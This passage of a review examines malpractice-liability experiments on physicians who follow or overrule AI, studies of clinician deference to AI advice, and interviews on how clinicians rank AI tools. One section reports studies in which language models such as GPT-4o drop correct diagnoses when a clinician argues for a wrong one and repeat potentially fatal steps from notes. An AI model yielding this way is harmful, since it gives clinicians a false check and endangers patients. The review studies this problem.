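For a 2020 experiment, Tobia and colleagues adapted a chemotherapy case from Price and colleagues. The case concerns a choice between a standard and a non-standard dose, whereas a missed bleed is an error of perception. The patient was harmed whatever the AI recommended and whatever the physician chose. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults in 2023, and with 248 German physicians in 2023 and 2024. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

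Both teams compared the ratings with four models of how people might judge liability. Under the "follow AI" model, physicians who accept the AI's recommendation seem more reasonable than those who reject it, whatever the dose. Under the "follow standard care" model, only the dose matters. The "follow both" model predicts the highest rating for a physician who gives the standard dose on the AI's advice and the lowest for one who gives the non-standard dose against it. The other two physicians, who follow either the AI or standard practice but not both, fall in between. Under the "discretionary" model, all four physicians get similar ratings.

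The mean ratings were as follows.

| Physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave standard dose, as AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave standard dose against AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave non-standard dose, as AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave non-standard dose against AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

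The journal prints the German physicians' rating for a non-standard dose given on the AI's advice as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. The reported differences between the groups fit a rating of 6.07.

The American ratings fit the "follow both" model. In 2020, the AI's support raised a physician's rating by 1.22 points at either dose, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. In 2023, the figures were 0.42 and 0.29. American participants gave the AI's advice somewhat more weight than standard practice. Tobia and colleagues also checked whether these averages came from two camps, one judging only by the AI's advice and the other only by standard care. They found no sign of this, as the ratings in each group clustered around a single peak.

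Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American result as a replication. The pattern recurred, but the effect of the AI's support was only about a third as large as before. Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as its use became more common. The smaller effect suggests the opposite, though two surveys with differently recruited participants can't establish a trend.

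Price and colleagues interpret the law as making the standard dose the safe choice whatever the AI advises. In 2020, however, Americans gave a lower rating to the physician who chose that dose against the AI's advice than to the one who followed the AI's advice to use a non-standard dose. By 2023 the difference was not significant.

German physicians were more lenient than American laypeople, rating the decisions about 0.67 points higher on average. Tacconelli and colleagues think the "follow both" model also describes the physicians best, but "follow AI" fits at least as well. The physicians rated a non-standard dose on the AI's advice as highly as a standard one, and the statistical interaction that "follow both" predicts was not significant. With only about 60 physicians in each group, the experiment can't show which model is better. All the physicians came from four university hospitals,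 and they may have had less experience of lawsuits than court-appointed experts.

German laypeople gave the AI less weight. Its support raised their rating of a standard dose by 0.30 points, but their rating of a non-standard dose by only 0.07.

Tacconelli and colleagues also report that accepting and rejecting non-standard advice were "statistically equivalent" in all three samples. Their test counts any difference below half a standard deviation, or about 0.7 points for the German physicians, as equivalent. These physicians could therefore still favour acceptance by as much as 0.67 points, nearly the 0.71 by which Americans favoured accepting standard advice over rejecting it. The data rule out a large legal difference between accepting and rejecting non-standard advice, but not a moderate one.

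### An AI in a junior doctor's place

None of these experiments compares the AI with a human adviser, and a radiologist who dismissed a colleague's correct warning might be blamed just as much as one who dismissed an AI's. A study of consent to surgery does make this comparison, although it concerns delegating a task rather than disagreeing about a diagnosis. In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) asked 376 UK adults about Robin, a patient who needs gallbladder removal. Depending on the version, the treating surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI app called Consent-GPT explains the risks and answers Robin's questions before the operation. All participants read the same conversation. In the two versions where the surgeon delegated it, they also read that the surgeon checked the signed form.

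Most people accepted consent through the AI, but less firmly than consent through a doctor. When participants rated the validity of Robin's consent from 0 to 100, 63 percent of those who read about the AI gave a score in the top band, compared with 89 percent for the junior doctor and 86 percent for the surgeon. The ratings for the two doctors did not differ significantly, so delegating the conversation to a junior doctor made little difference to the perceived validity of the consent.

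Allen and colleagues then described a complication that occurred even though the surgeon had operated carefully, and asked whether Robin would be justified in suing the hospital. If Robin had been warned, the median answer on the same scale was 20 when the AI was supposed to give the warning and 10 when either doctor was. If nobody had mentioned the complication, the medians were 81 for the AI, 71 for the junior doctor and 75 for the surgeon. Support for suing depended far more on whether Robin had been warned than on who was supposed to give the warning, but it was somewhat higher with the AI in both situations.

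The conversation with a doctor lasted ten minutes on the morning of the operation, while Robin could use the app at any time in the two weeks before. More time to ask questions should favour the AI, so this difference probably doesn't explain its lower scores. But participants may have valued meeting a doctor in person.

These participants also trusted doctors twice as much as specialised AI for accurate medical advice, with average ratings of 8.4 and 4.1 out of 10. This lower trust in AI is compatible with the penalty for radiologists who contradict it. The AI in the radiology vignettes turned out to be right, and people who doubt AI in general can still blame a doctor for ignoring a correct warning.

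The consent study covered only lawsuits against the hospital. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, found that people held a hospital more responsible, and were more inclined to complain or sue, if AI had been involved in the harm than if a physician had acted alone. The effect was weaker when physicians had worked interactively with the AI, so a hospital that wants to avoid blame has a reason to show that its doctors work this way, even though the doctors may then seem more responsible for the result.

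Some people also blame the AI itself, but courts have to assign that blame to a person or company. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US participants to divide fault in incidents outside clinical care, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36 percent assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI.

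When participants had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the method of calculation. In a hospital, the user would often be the clinician. Nobody has shown that jurors would treat a doctor like the users in these stories, but if they did, some of the blame for the AI would fall on the doctor, making the doctor a liability sink.

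### From individual answers to verdicts

Unlike a real jury, participants in these experiments did not hear from both sides' experts or discuss the case. Tobia and colleagues suggest that one expert would probably favour taking the AI's advice and the other oppose it, and that laypeople might tend to believe one kind of expert more. A radiologist's lawyer could also present evidence that a short vignette mostly leaves out, such as the AI's error rates, other radiologists' readings of the same scan, and how faint the bleed was.

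Jury discussion could make the AI penalty larger or smaller. If 56 percent of the population would side with the patient, a randomly drawn jury of twelve would begin with a majority for the patient about 56 percent of the time. If 73 percent would, it would do so about 92 percent of the time. Where the initial majority usually prevails, a 17-point gap in individual judgments could become a 36-point gap in verdicts. But a juror who points out that AI raises many false alarms might persuade the rest, as disclosing the error rate persuaded participants in the experiment.

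Jurors may also misunderstand what the AI recommended. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who completed their survey for failing questions about the vignette. The results held when the researchers included them, but a court has no such test for jurors.

### The incentive to agree with the AI

In the brain bleed experiment, participants were harsher on a radiologist who rejected a correct AI flag than on one who had no AI. They therefore did not treat the AI as a junior colleague, whose work a doctor can reject without a special reason. But they were significantly more lenient toward a radiologist who agreed with the AI only when they also learned how rarely its all-clears were wrong, so they didn't fully treat it as a senior colleague either.

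The chemotherapy experiments can't show whether the same is true of treatment, because they had no comparison group in which the physician worked without AI. The higher ratings for following the AI's advice could mean that agreeing with it protected the physician, that disagreeing counted against the physician, or both.

Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology experiments, sees a risk that radiologists will stop contradicting AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, he says that patients would then face anxiety and unnecessary tests, and that everybody would pay for the extra care.

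The earlier worked example shows how strong this incentive could be. Only 18 of the 464 patients whom the AI alone flagged had the disease. A doctor who dismissed all 464 flags would spare 446 healthy patients a further test but miss 18 cases, and in any lawsuit over them would face a jury that knew about the AI's warning. A doctor who ordered a reliable test for everyone flagged would avoid those lawsuits, and few healthy patients would sue over an extra scan.

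Tobia and colleagues emphasise that a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely the patient is to come to harm. If a physician is confident that the AI's advice is dangerous, following it may make blame less likely after an injury but make the injury itself more likely. In the brain bleed case, 50 percent of participants sided against a radiologist who agreed with the AI, and 73 percent against one who disagreed. If those shares are a rough guide, overruling the AI lowers a doctor's total risk only if it reduces the chance of harm by nearly a third.

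At least one hospital, in Shenzhen, has written a similar incentive into its own rules. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* reports that a clinician there who "overrides a correct AI recommendation" is liable for the resulting harm. Because the clinician can't know at the time whether the recommendation is correct, a doctor who has good reasons for overruling the AI but turns out to be wrong could be liable under this rule. Under negligence law, liability would depend on whether the decision was reasonable.

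Patients may add to the pressure. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, raise the concern that patients will lose confidence in a radiologist whose reading differs from the AI's. Dina, Tent and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistance to Autonomy*, summarise earlier experiments as showing that patients react badly when the two conflict.

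Dina and colleagues plan to test how blame changes as AI takes over more of the decision. They will ask Romanian adults to judge four ways of planning facial surgery, from an AI that only analyses images to one whose plan the surgeon reviews but rarely changes. They expect responsibility to shift from the surgeon to the developer, but had not collected any data when they published the plan in September 2026.

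None of these experiments includes a doctor who is right to overrule an AI. Every malpractice vignette describes a harmed patient, and whenever the doctor rejects the AI's advice, the advice is correct. The results therefore cannot show whether people give doctors credit for rejecting bad advice.

The radiology experiments also leave out the harm of following a false positive. Suppose the AI in the stroke case had flagged a harmless calcium deposit as a bleed, and the radiologist had deferred to it. The patient would not have received t-PA and might have been left disabled by a stroke the drug could have treated. If jurors blamed the radiologist for that as readily as for a missed bleed, agreeing with the AI would no longer be the safer choice.

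## Experiments on who yields when clinician and AI disagree

Jurors' attitudes give doctors a reason to agree with an AI. To measure how often doctors do agree, researchers give clinicians cases with advice that is sometimes wrong, then compare their decisions with the advice. Some experiments also vary how the AI is presented or when clinicians see its advice, to test whether its role affects their decisions.

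### The same advice under two labels

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed chest X-rays from eight patients to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each case came with diagnostic advice, which was accurate for six patients and inaccurate for two. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

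The radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnostic accuracy. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses less accurate under either label. About 28 percent of the radiologists and 42 percent of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received inaccurate advice. Some of them would have erred anyway, but we can't tell how many because the experiment had no comparison group without advice.

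*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a follow-up with 222 physicians. All the advice was correct, so a correct diagnosis usually meant that the physician had followed it. Physicians were more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from AI, though the difference was not significant in either specialty alone. According to the abstract, they rated AI advice higher than human advice, but the ratings in the results barely differ. In both experiments, doctors' opinions of the advice poorly predicted whether they followed it. Both also predate doctors' everyday use of language models, and "AI" may now suggest a different kind of adviser.

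*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) varied the rank of the human advisers between experiments. In the first, laypeople looked for fractures in X-rays with advice from an AI or, supposedly, from other participants. They took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI's advice but agreed with it as often as with the human advice. In the second, the human advisers were supposedly expert radiologists, and participants again responded more slowly to the AI.

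These experiments compare an AI with a person, so they can't show what would happen if a hospital introduced the same AI as a junior to some doctors and as a senior to others. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes work by Calisto and colleagues that comes closer. Junior clinicians benefited from an assertive AI, whereas experts preferred one that made suggestions. But tone is only part of rank, since a resident can sound certain and still need an attending's signature.

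In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues instead varied whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the clinician. Seventy clinicians took part, and in both orders the AI then summarized where the two opinions agreed and disagreed. In the preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, diagnostic scores were higher than with conventional resources by 9.9 points when the AI went first and by 6.8 when it went second. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

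### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure before and after seeing an AI's recommended doses. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the recommended doses if these would otherwise be given automatically. This arrangement resembled the AMA's Level II, in which treatment goes ahead unless a physician intervenes.

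Over 228 trials, the physicians stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations. The figure rises to 92 percent if it includes cases in which they asked for a senior's help or a second opinion, which Festor and colleagues assume would usually have led to rejection. They also stopped 29 percent of the safe recommendations. In total, they stopped roughly 63 unsafe and 44 safe recommendations, so about four in ten of those they stopped were safe. Stopping a safe dose was not necessarily a mistake, because nobody knows the best dose for a given patient with sepsis. Even before they saw the AI's advice, physicians prescribed very different doses for the same patient.

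Junior physicians, with less than five years' experience in intensive care, asked for a second opinion in 70 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for seniors. Partly as a result, juniors stopped or escalated 94 percent of unsafe recommendations, about as many as seniors did (91 percent). Among all physicians, requests for a second opinion rose from 40 percent before the AI's recommendation to 57 percent after an unsafe one, but did not rise after a safe one. Many physicians did roughly what Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement would require without being told to.

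A recommendation could still influence physicians who stopped it. Festor and colleagues measured influence as how far a physician moved from their first dose toward the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A physician who planned 100 ml of fluid an hour, saw a recommendation of 200 and settled on 150 would score 0.5. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. In at least one case, though, most of the physicians who moved toward unsafe advice also asked for help.

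Eye-tracking, which worked for half of the physicians, showed that they looked more at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's chart and monitor. A second opinion is supposed to prompt physicians to look at the evidence again. But the unsafe doses were extreme. According to a companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors who piloted the cases showed 93 percent agreement with the safe and unsafe ratings. Physicians may therefore have needed no further evidence to reject the unsafe doses, whereas a moderate overdose would be harder to catch.

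The nurse also tried three times to change each physician's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Two, both junior, gave in and accepted it.

### Who was right when readers disagreed with the AI

Researchers can check more reliably who was right when clinicians diagnose from images. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnose 100 photographs alone and again three months later with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. The AI's main diagnosis was correct for 95 of the photographs. The clinicians' unaided diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings, and they switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of those (79.2 percent).

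| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Disagreements with the AI | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Correct after accepting | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Correct after rejecting | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| Accuracy with the AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |

Professors rejected the AI's answer most often, but fewer than half of those rejections led to a correct diagnosis. The professors also did worse than the senior residents. Every group would have done better by always adopting the AI's answer.

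The clinicians were selective about when they deferred, however. The published counts imply that when they first disagreed with the AI, they rejected its diagnosis at least two thirds of the time if it was wrong, compared with about 15 percent of the time if it was right. Wrong advice still influenced some diagnoses. In 41 to 46 readings the clinician was first right and the AI was wrong, and 13 of these, or about three in ten, ended in a wrong diagnosis. When a correct first diagnosis matched the AI's, only about 4 percent later became wrong, presumably because people don't always read a photograph the same way.

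Two features of the design favoured the AI. The researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if two otologists had agreed on it, and the same two had labelled the images used to train the AI. They also excluded photographs on which the two disagreed, which were probably the hardest. The study had no group that reread the photographs unaided, so it is unclear how much clinicians would have improved in three months without the AI.

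*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study in Singapore, shows why a single acceptance rate can mislead. The AI was right in 67 percent of the cases that it flagged and a consultant cleared, while consultants were right in 80 percent of the cases that they flagged and the AI cleared. If consultants had always deferred to the AI, they would have caught cancer in 157 readings where they had missed it, but missed it in 66 where they had found it. Junior residents would have lost less by deferring, since they were right in 63 percent of the cases that only they flagged. The study used a set of mammograms with a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening, so these percentages would not apply in a clinic.

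Seniority does not reliably predict who yields. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found mixed results in ten studies of how expertise affected clinicians' actions. Findings on attitudes were more consistent. In four of five studies, experts trusted AI less or thought it less helpful.

Experience may matter more for resisting bad advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents assessed synthetic breast-imaging cases with AI estimates that either fitted the case or conflicted with it. Advanced residents chose the right management about 90 percent of the time either way. The overall figures imply that early-stage residents did so 77 percent of the time when the estimate fitted the case and 45 percent when it conflicted. The residents as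 a group had little confidence in the conflicting estimates, so the early-stage residents may have doubted the advice and still followed it.

But experience can also make doctors resist good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* is a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer of the gullet. Examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16 percent of cases, and the experienced examiners were more likely than the others to change to a wrong decision.

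### Adding a recommendation to the information

An AI that only organises information, which the AMA calls assistive, gives a clinician no recommendation to defer to. Adding a treatment recommendation makes it an adviser. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared these two roles in emergency care for injured children. Under time pressure, 35 clinicians decided whether the patients in 12 vignettes needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They worked without AI, with a display that summarised the findings, or with the same display plus a risk estimate and a recommendation. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

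The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as without AI, and the clinicians took no longer to decide. With information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high, which could be due to chance. Comparing recommendations with information alone isolates the effect of changing the AI's role. That odds ratio was 1.44, which was not significant either (p = 0.15). The full display helped, but the experiment can't establish that the recommendation was the reason.

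The timing of the recommendation made the comparison harder to interpret. It appeared only after the spoken description of the patient ended, and in a third of the decisions the clinician had already answered and moved on. Clinicians who stayed to see it rarely changed an answer. After a correct recommendation, they corrected 15 wrong answers and left 51 wrong. After an incorrect one, they abandoned 2 right answers and kept 29. Deciding first, as Kempt and Nagel and others recommend, may therefore protect clinicians from bad advice but also lead them to ignore much of the good advice. The ear specialists yielded far more often, perhaps because after three months they no longer felt committed to their first diagnosis.

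Some clinicians also saw the AI as more authoritative than the display suggested. One surgical resident said they might be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency, because they assumed it had learned from the best standard of care.

### When the model gives way

When a clinician disagrees with a language model, the model may change its answer, unlike software that reads photographs, which gives the same answer whoever is using it. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, gave three models 308 multiple-choice clinical questions, along with an answer from a clinician whose stated rank varied. The following table shows how often each model switched to the clinician's answer when the two differed.

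| Model | Student | Resident | Attending physician | Specialist in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 3.2% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 3.1% | 4.4% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 14.4% |

The models treated rank as evidence, which is reasonable up to a point, since specialists are usually right more often than students. But GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 scored lower when a student gave them the right answer than when no one gave them an answer. A claimed track record had a similar effect to rank. GPT-4o changed its answer in 0.8 percent of cases when the prompt described the physician as wrong in all nine previous cases, and in 18.8 percent when the physician was described as right in all nine.

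A clinician's reasoning influenced GPT-4o's answers much more than the clinician's rank did. When GPT-4o's first answer was wrong and a clinician gave a valid argument for the right one, it switched in 93.5 percent of cases, compared with 19.6 percent when the clinician gave no argument. The researchers also had GPT-4o write a plausible argument for each wrong option. When these were presented as a clinician's reasoning, GPT-4o switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 31.2 percent of cases, compared with 1.2 percent without an argument.

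To be the peer that Kempt and Nagel require, a language model must exchange reasons and yield only to good ones. GPT-4o was partly sensitive to the quality of reasons, yielding to good ones about three times as often as to bad ones. The number of physicians who disagreed with it also had an effect. When one physician named a wrong answer without giving reasons, GPT-4o changed 1.4 percent of its correct answers. When three named the same wrong answer, it changed 22 percent. Telling the model that a clinical guideline supported its original answer cut the 22 percent to about 1 percent, although the model was given no evidence that the guideline existed.

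AI models differ greatly in how readily they give up a diagnosis when a clinician argues for another. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. GPT-4o always abandoned a wrong diagnosis when a clinician argued for the correct one, but it also abandoned a correct diagnosis in 97 percent of cases when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5, set to reason at length before answering, abandoned wrong diagnoses in about 27 percent of cases and correct ones in about 6 percent. Lopez and colleagues call GPT-4o's pattern conformist and GPT-5's dogmatic.

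Clinicians can steer a model without arguing with it. In the same study, the models listed possible diagnoses first on their own and then after reading a clinician's notes, with instructions to do their own analysis. Expert notes that included the correct diagnosis raised the share of lists containing it by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though some models may have copied it from the notes. Notes that omitted it lowered the share by 5.4 points. These notes also proposed harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78 percent of the steps that expert raters considered potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11 percent.

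### A second opinion from a model that has read the first

The same thing happened when real clinicians used a model. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was supposed to reason independently even when it gave its opinion second. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that, in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it went second, compared with 3 percent when it went first.

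Agreement from such an AI is weaker evidence than it appears. In the earlier example, the clinician and the AI each made 100 unrelated errors in 1,000 diagnoses, and an AI that judged alone would contradict 90 of the clinician's errors. If the clinician instead argues for a diagnosis first and the AI yields at GPT-4o's rates (31.2 percent of the time when it would have been right and 93.5 percent when it would have been wrong), it contradicts only about 62 of those errors. The share of agreed diagnoses that are wrong then rises from 1.2 to about 4 percent.

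The AI's accuracy rises from 90 to nearly 96 percent because it adopts so many of the clinician's correct answers. A hospital that tracked only that accuracy would conclude that sharing the clinician's reasoning had improved the AI, even though it had made the AI a worse check on the clinician. These rates come from exam questions and fabricated arguments, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is on a ward.

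For conformist models, Lopez and colleagues advise clinicians to get the model's view before sharing their own. Clinicians can still follow the advice to decide before they see the AI's output by writing down a diagnosis, giving the model the findings without it, and then comparing their diagnosis with the model's. When the model must see the doctor's reasoning, it helps to add a statement that the doctor is unsure of it. In the three models that Lopez and colleagues tested this way, the statement recovered the correct diagnoses that had been lost because of misguided notes, and kept the benefit of expert notes.

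### From the laboratory to the ward

Experiments can show that changing the advice changes decisions, because the researchers control everything else. The rates observed are harder to apply to clinical practice, partly because experimenters include many errors in the advice to study them. In the intensive care simulation, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If only 1 in 100 were unsafe and physicians behaved as they did in the simulation, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Physicians who noticed that nearly all of their interventions were unnecessary would probably intervene less, and so let more unsafe doses through.

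Unlike clinicians on a real ward, Festor's physicians could take as long as they liked, and nobody in any of these simulations faced a complaint or a lawsuit over a decision. Time pressure would probably make clinicians defer to the AI more, while fear of blame could make them defer more or less.

Using the same tool for months may not teach clinicians when to distrust it. In experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI labelled 60 fictitious patients as either highly or poorly responsive to a new drug. The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked, and the 105 physicians in the first experiment saw after each decision whether the patient had recovered. They still treated 89 percent of the supposedly responsive patients and 56 percent of the others, and judged the drug more effective in the first group. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians,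 the drug had no effect, yet participants rated its effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for the supposedly responsive patients and 47 for the rest.

These physicians knew nothing about the disease or how well the AI had been tested, so relying on its labels was not unreasonable at first. But their own choices then kept them from seeing the evidence against it, because someone who treats 89 percent of 30 patients leaves only about three untreated for comparison. Doctors on a ward who nearly always follow an AI would have the same difficulty, since they would seldom see what happens when they don't.

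Radiologists who use AI in practice say they defer to it far less than many participants in these experiments did. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about software that detects brain bleeds, none of 23 neuroradiologists and only 2 of 42 other radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their own reading. They may have learned to distrust the tool from its false alarms, or they may resemble the radiologists in Gaube's first experiment, who thought less of AI advice but followed it anyway. About half said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and in those cases a false confirmation would be easy to miss.

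## What clinicians say about the AI's rank and their own accountability

The radiologists who said they distrusted a bleed detector when it contradicted them said so in response to a survey question about trust. Interviewers can also ask clinicians what kind of adviser they consider an AI to be, and what they expect to happen to them if they follow or overrule it.

### Second opinions on melanoma

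Between October 2023 and February 2024, Partridge and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, most of them in Australia or New Zealand. Seventeen were dermatologists, six were general practitioners (GPs) and seven were melanographers, who photograph patients' skin and pick out suspicious spots for a dermatologist. Twenty-five had used imaging systems with AI tools, in research or in their clinics.

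Clinicians who used the AI for second opinions disagreed about its rank. Some likened it to a peer. One GP compared it to having another person in the room and said it had "swarm intelligence" because of its large training set. A dermatologist called it "a less expert colleague, perhaps", because it had not yet been validated, but still admitted second-guessing their own judgement after using it.

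Second opinions were the exception, however. Experienced clinicians usually made up their minds first and then ran the AI for confirmation. They sought its opinion only in the few cases that still puzzled them. One dermatologist said the AI changed only their confidence. A GP's team examined every patient before running the AI so that its output could not influence their judgment.

Clinicians also described what they did when they disagreed with the AI. One dermatologist would remove a lesion they thought should come out even if the AI classified it as benign, as they would if a colleague had disagreed. When the AI flagged a lesion, clinicians took this as a reason to make sure they had examined it properly. Under this approach, the AI can prompt more checks but can't prevent an operation, although other interviewees hoped it would spare patients the removal of harmless moles.

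Clinicians who use the AI for reassurance risk false confirmation. One dermatologist said, "Whenever I think something's benign, AI reassures my decision." If the clinician and the AI both miss a melanoma, the clinician will be more confident about sending the patient home.

Clinicians may also change their minds more often than they report. In the experiment by Yi and colleagues, even professors of ear medicine switched to the AI's diagnosis in most disagreements, but that AI was more accurate than they were. The clinicians in the melanoma study may have had good reason to defer to the AI less. One of them, a GP, said that GPs were outperforming the AI in their own research.

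### Bargaining over sepsis treatment

Doctors treating sepsis rarely find out whose judgment was right, unlike doctors who remove a mole and have a laboratory examine it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatment for four patients from real hospital records. For three of the four, the clinicians saw a recommendation from the AI Clinician, a model trained on past patients' treatment and survival. For the next four hours of care, it recommends one of five levels of fluid and one of five doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. The researchers chose moments when its recommendation differed from what clinicians had most often done.

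Seven participants ignored the AI throughout. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two accepted at least part of every one. The remaining twelve did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They treated the recommendation as added evidence and took the parts that convinced them. One doctor, for example, didn't object to the blood pressure drug but would have given fluids first and started the drug a couple of hours later if the fluids didn't work. Another agreed that the patient needed fluids and was glad to let the AI suggest how much.

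The negotiators rated the AI's usefulness at 4.6 out of 7, although it did not influence half of their decisions. The others rated it at 2.8. People who find an AI useful have more reason to negotiate with it, and seven of the twelve others had ignored it, so the ratings don't prove that negotiating makes an AI more useful.

Negotiating comes closest to the second-opinion role, but it has a drawback that doesn't arise with a yes-or-no diagnosis. The model chose its fluid and drug doses as a combination, so a doctor who takes one and changes the other gives a treatment that neither the model nor the doctor had first proposed. Sivaraman and colleagues say the effect of such a treatment on patients is unknown. A trial that recorded only whether doctors accepted or rejected each recommendation would miss these treatments.

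Eleven participants said they would want to examine the patient further, for instance by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help, and one would use such an examination to settle a disagreement with the AI. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, published in October 2026, an intensive care physician compared the AI itself to ultrasound, as an extension of the physical examination. On that view, the AI is a test and has no rank among colleagues.

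Another participant in the sepsis study suggested judging the AI by how often it matched their own decisions. If it matched 95 percent of the time, it could run overnight while the doctor slept. Such an AI might make a good deputy, but it would be a poor second opinion because it would repeat most of the doctor's mistakes.

### One tool, different ranks

Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other professionals for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*. An emergency doctor in his second year of practice said an AI that reminded him of a diagnosis he might have missed would be like "a silent supervisor". A senior cardiologist would not fully trust an AI until it had worked well on the hospital's own patients, which the researchers compare to putting a new colleague on probation.

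The melanoma interviews suggest that an AI's rank can also fall as its user gains experience. Experienced melanographers used the AI to check decisions they had already made, and noticed that new colleagues used it as a guide. One melanographer said she had relied on it most when she started and less as she saw more skin, but "definitely" still relied on it. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* describes a similar split, in which novices use AI for support while they learn and senior clinicians use it to challenge their own hypotheses.

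Several interviewees worried that the people most likely to follow an AI are the least able to notice its mistakes. A Jordanian surgeon said that a junior doctor's error usually shows, for example in an incomplete history or an uncertain voice, whereas an AI's wrong answer may sound confident. Seventeen of the 22 people interviewed in Jordan raised this concern. One dermatologist in the melanoma study had expected AI to help novices most but came to think that only experts could use it safely.

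However, reserving AI for experts would have a drawback, because in the ear experiment junior residents gained far more from the AI than professors did. Whether novices should be guided by AI therefore depends on how often it is wrong and whether they still learn to work without it.

Specialty can matter as much as seniority. Experts told Health Education England, which trained NHS staff, that an AI's suggestions were "equivalent at best" to their own judgement. Interviewees also warned that non-specialists might accept the same suggestions too readily.

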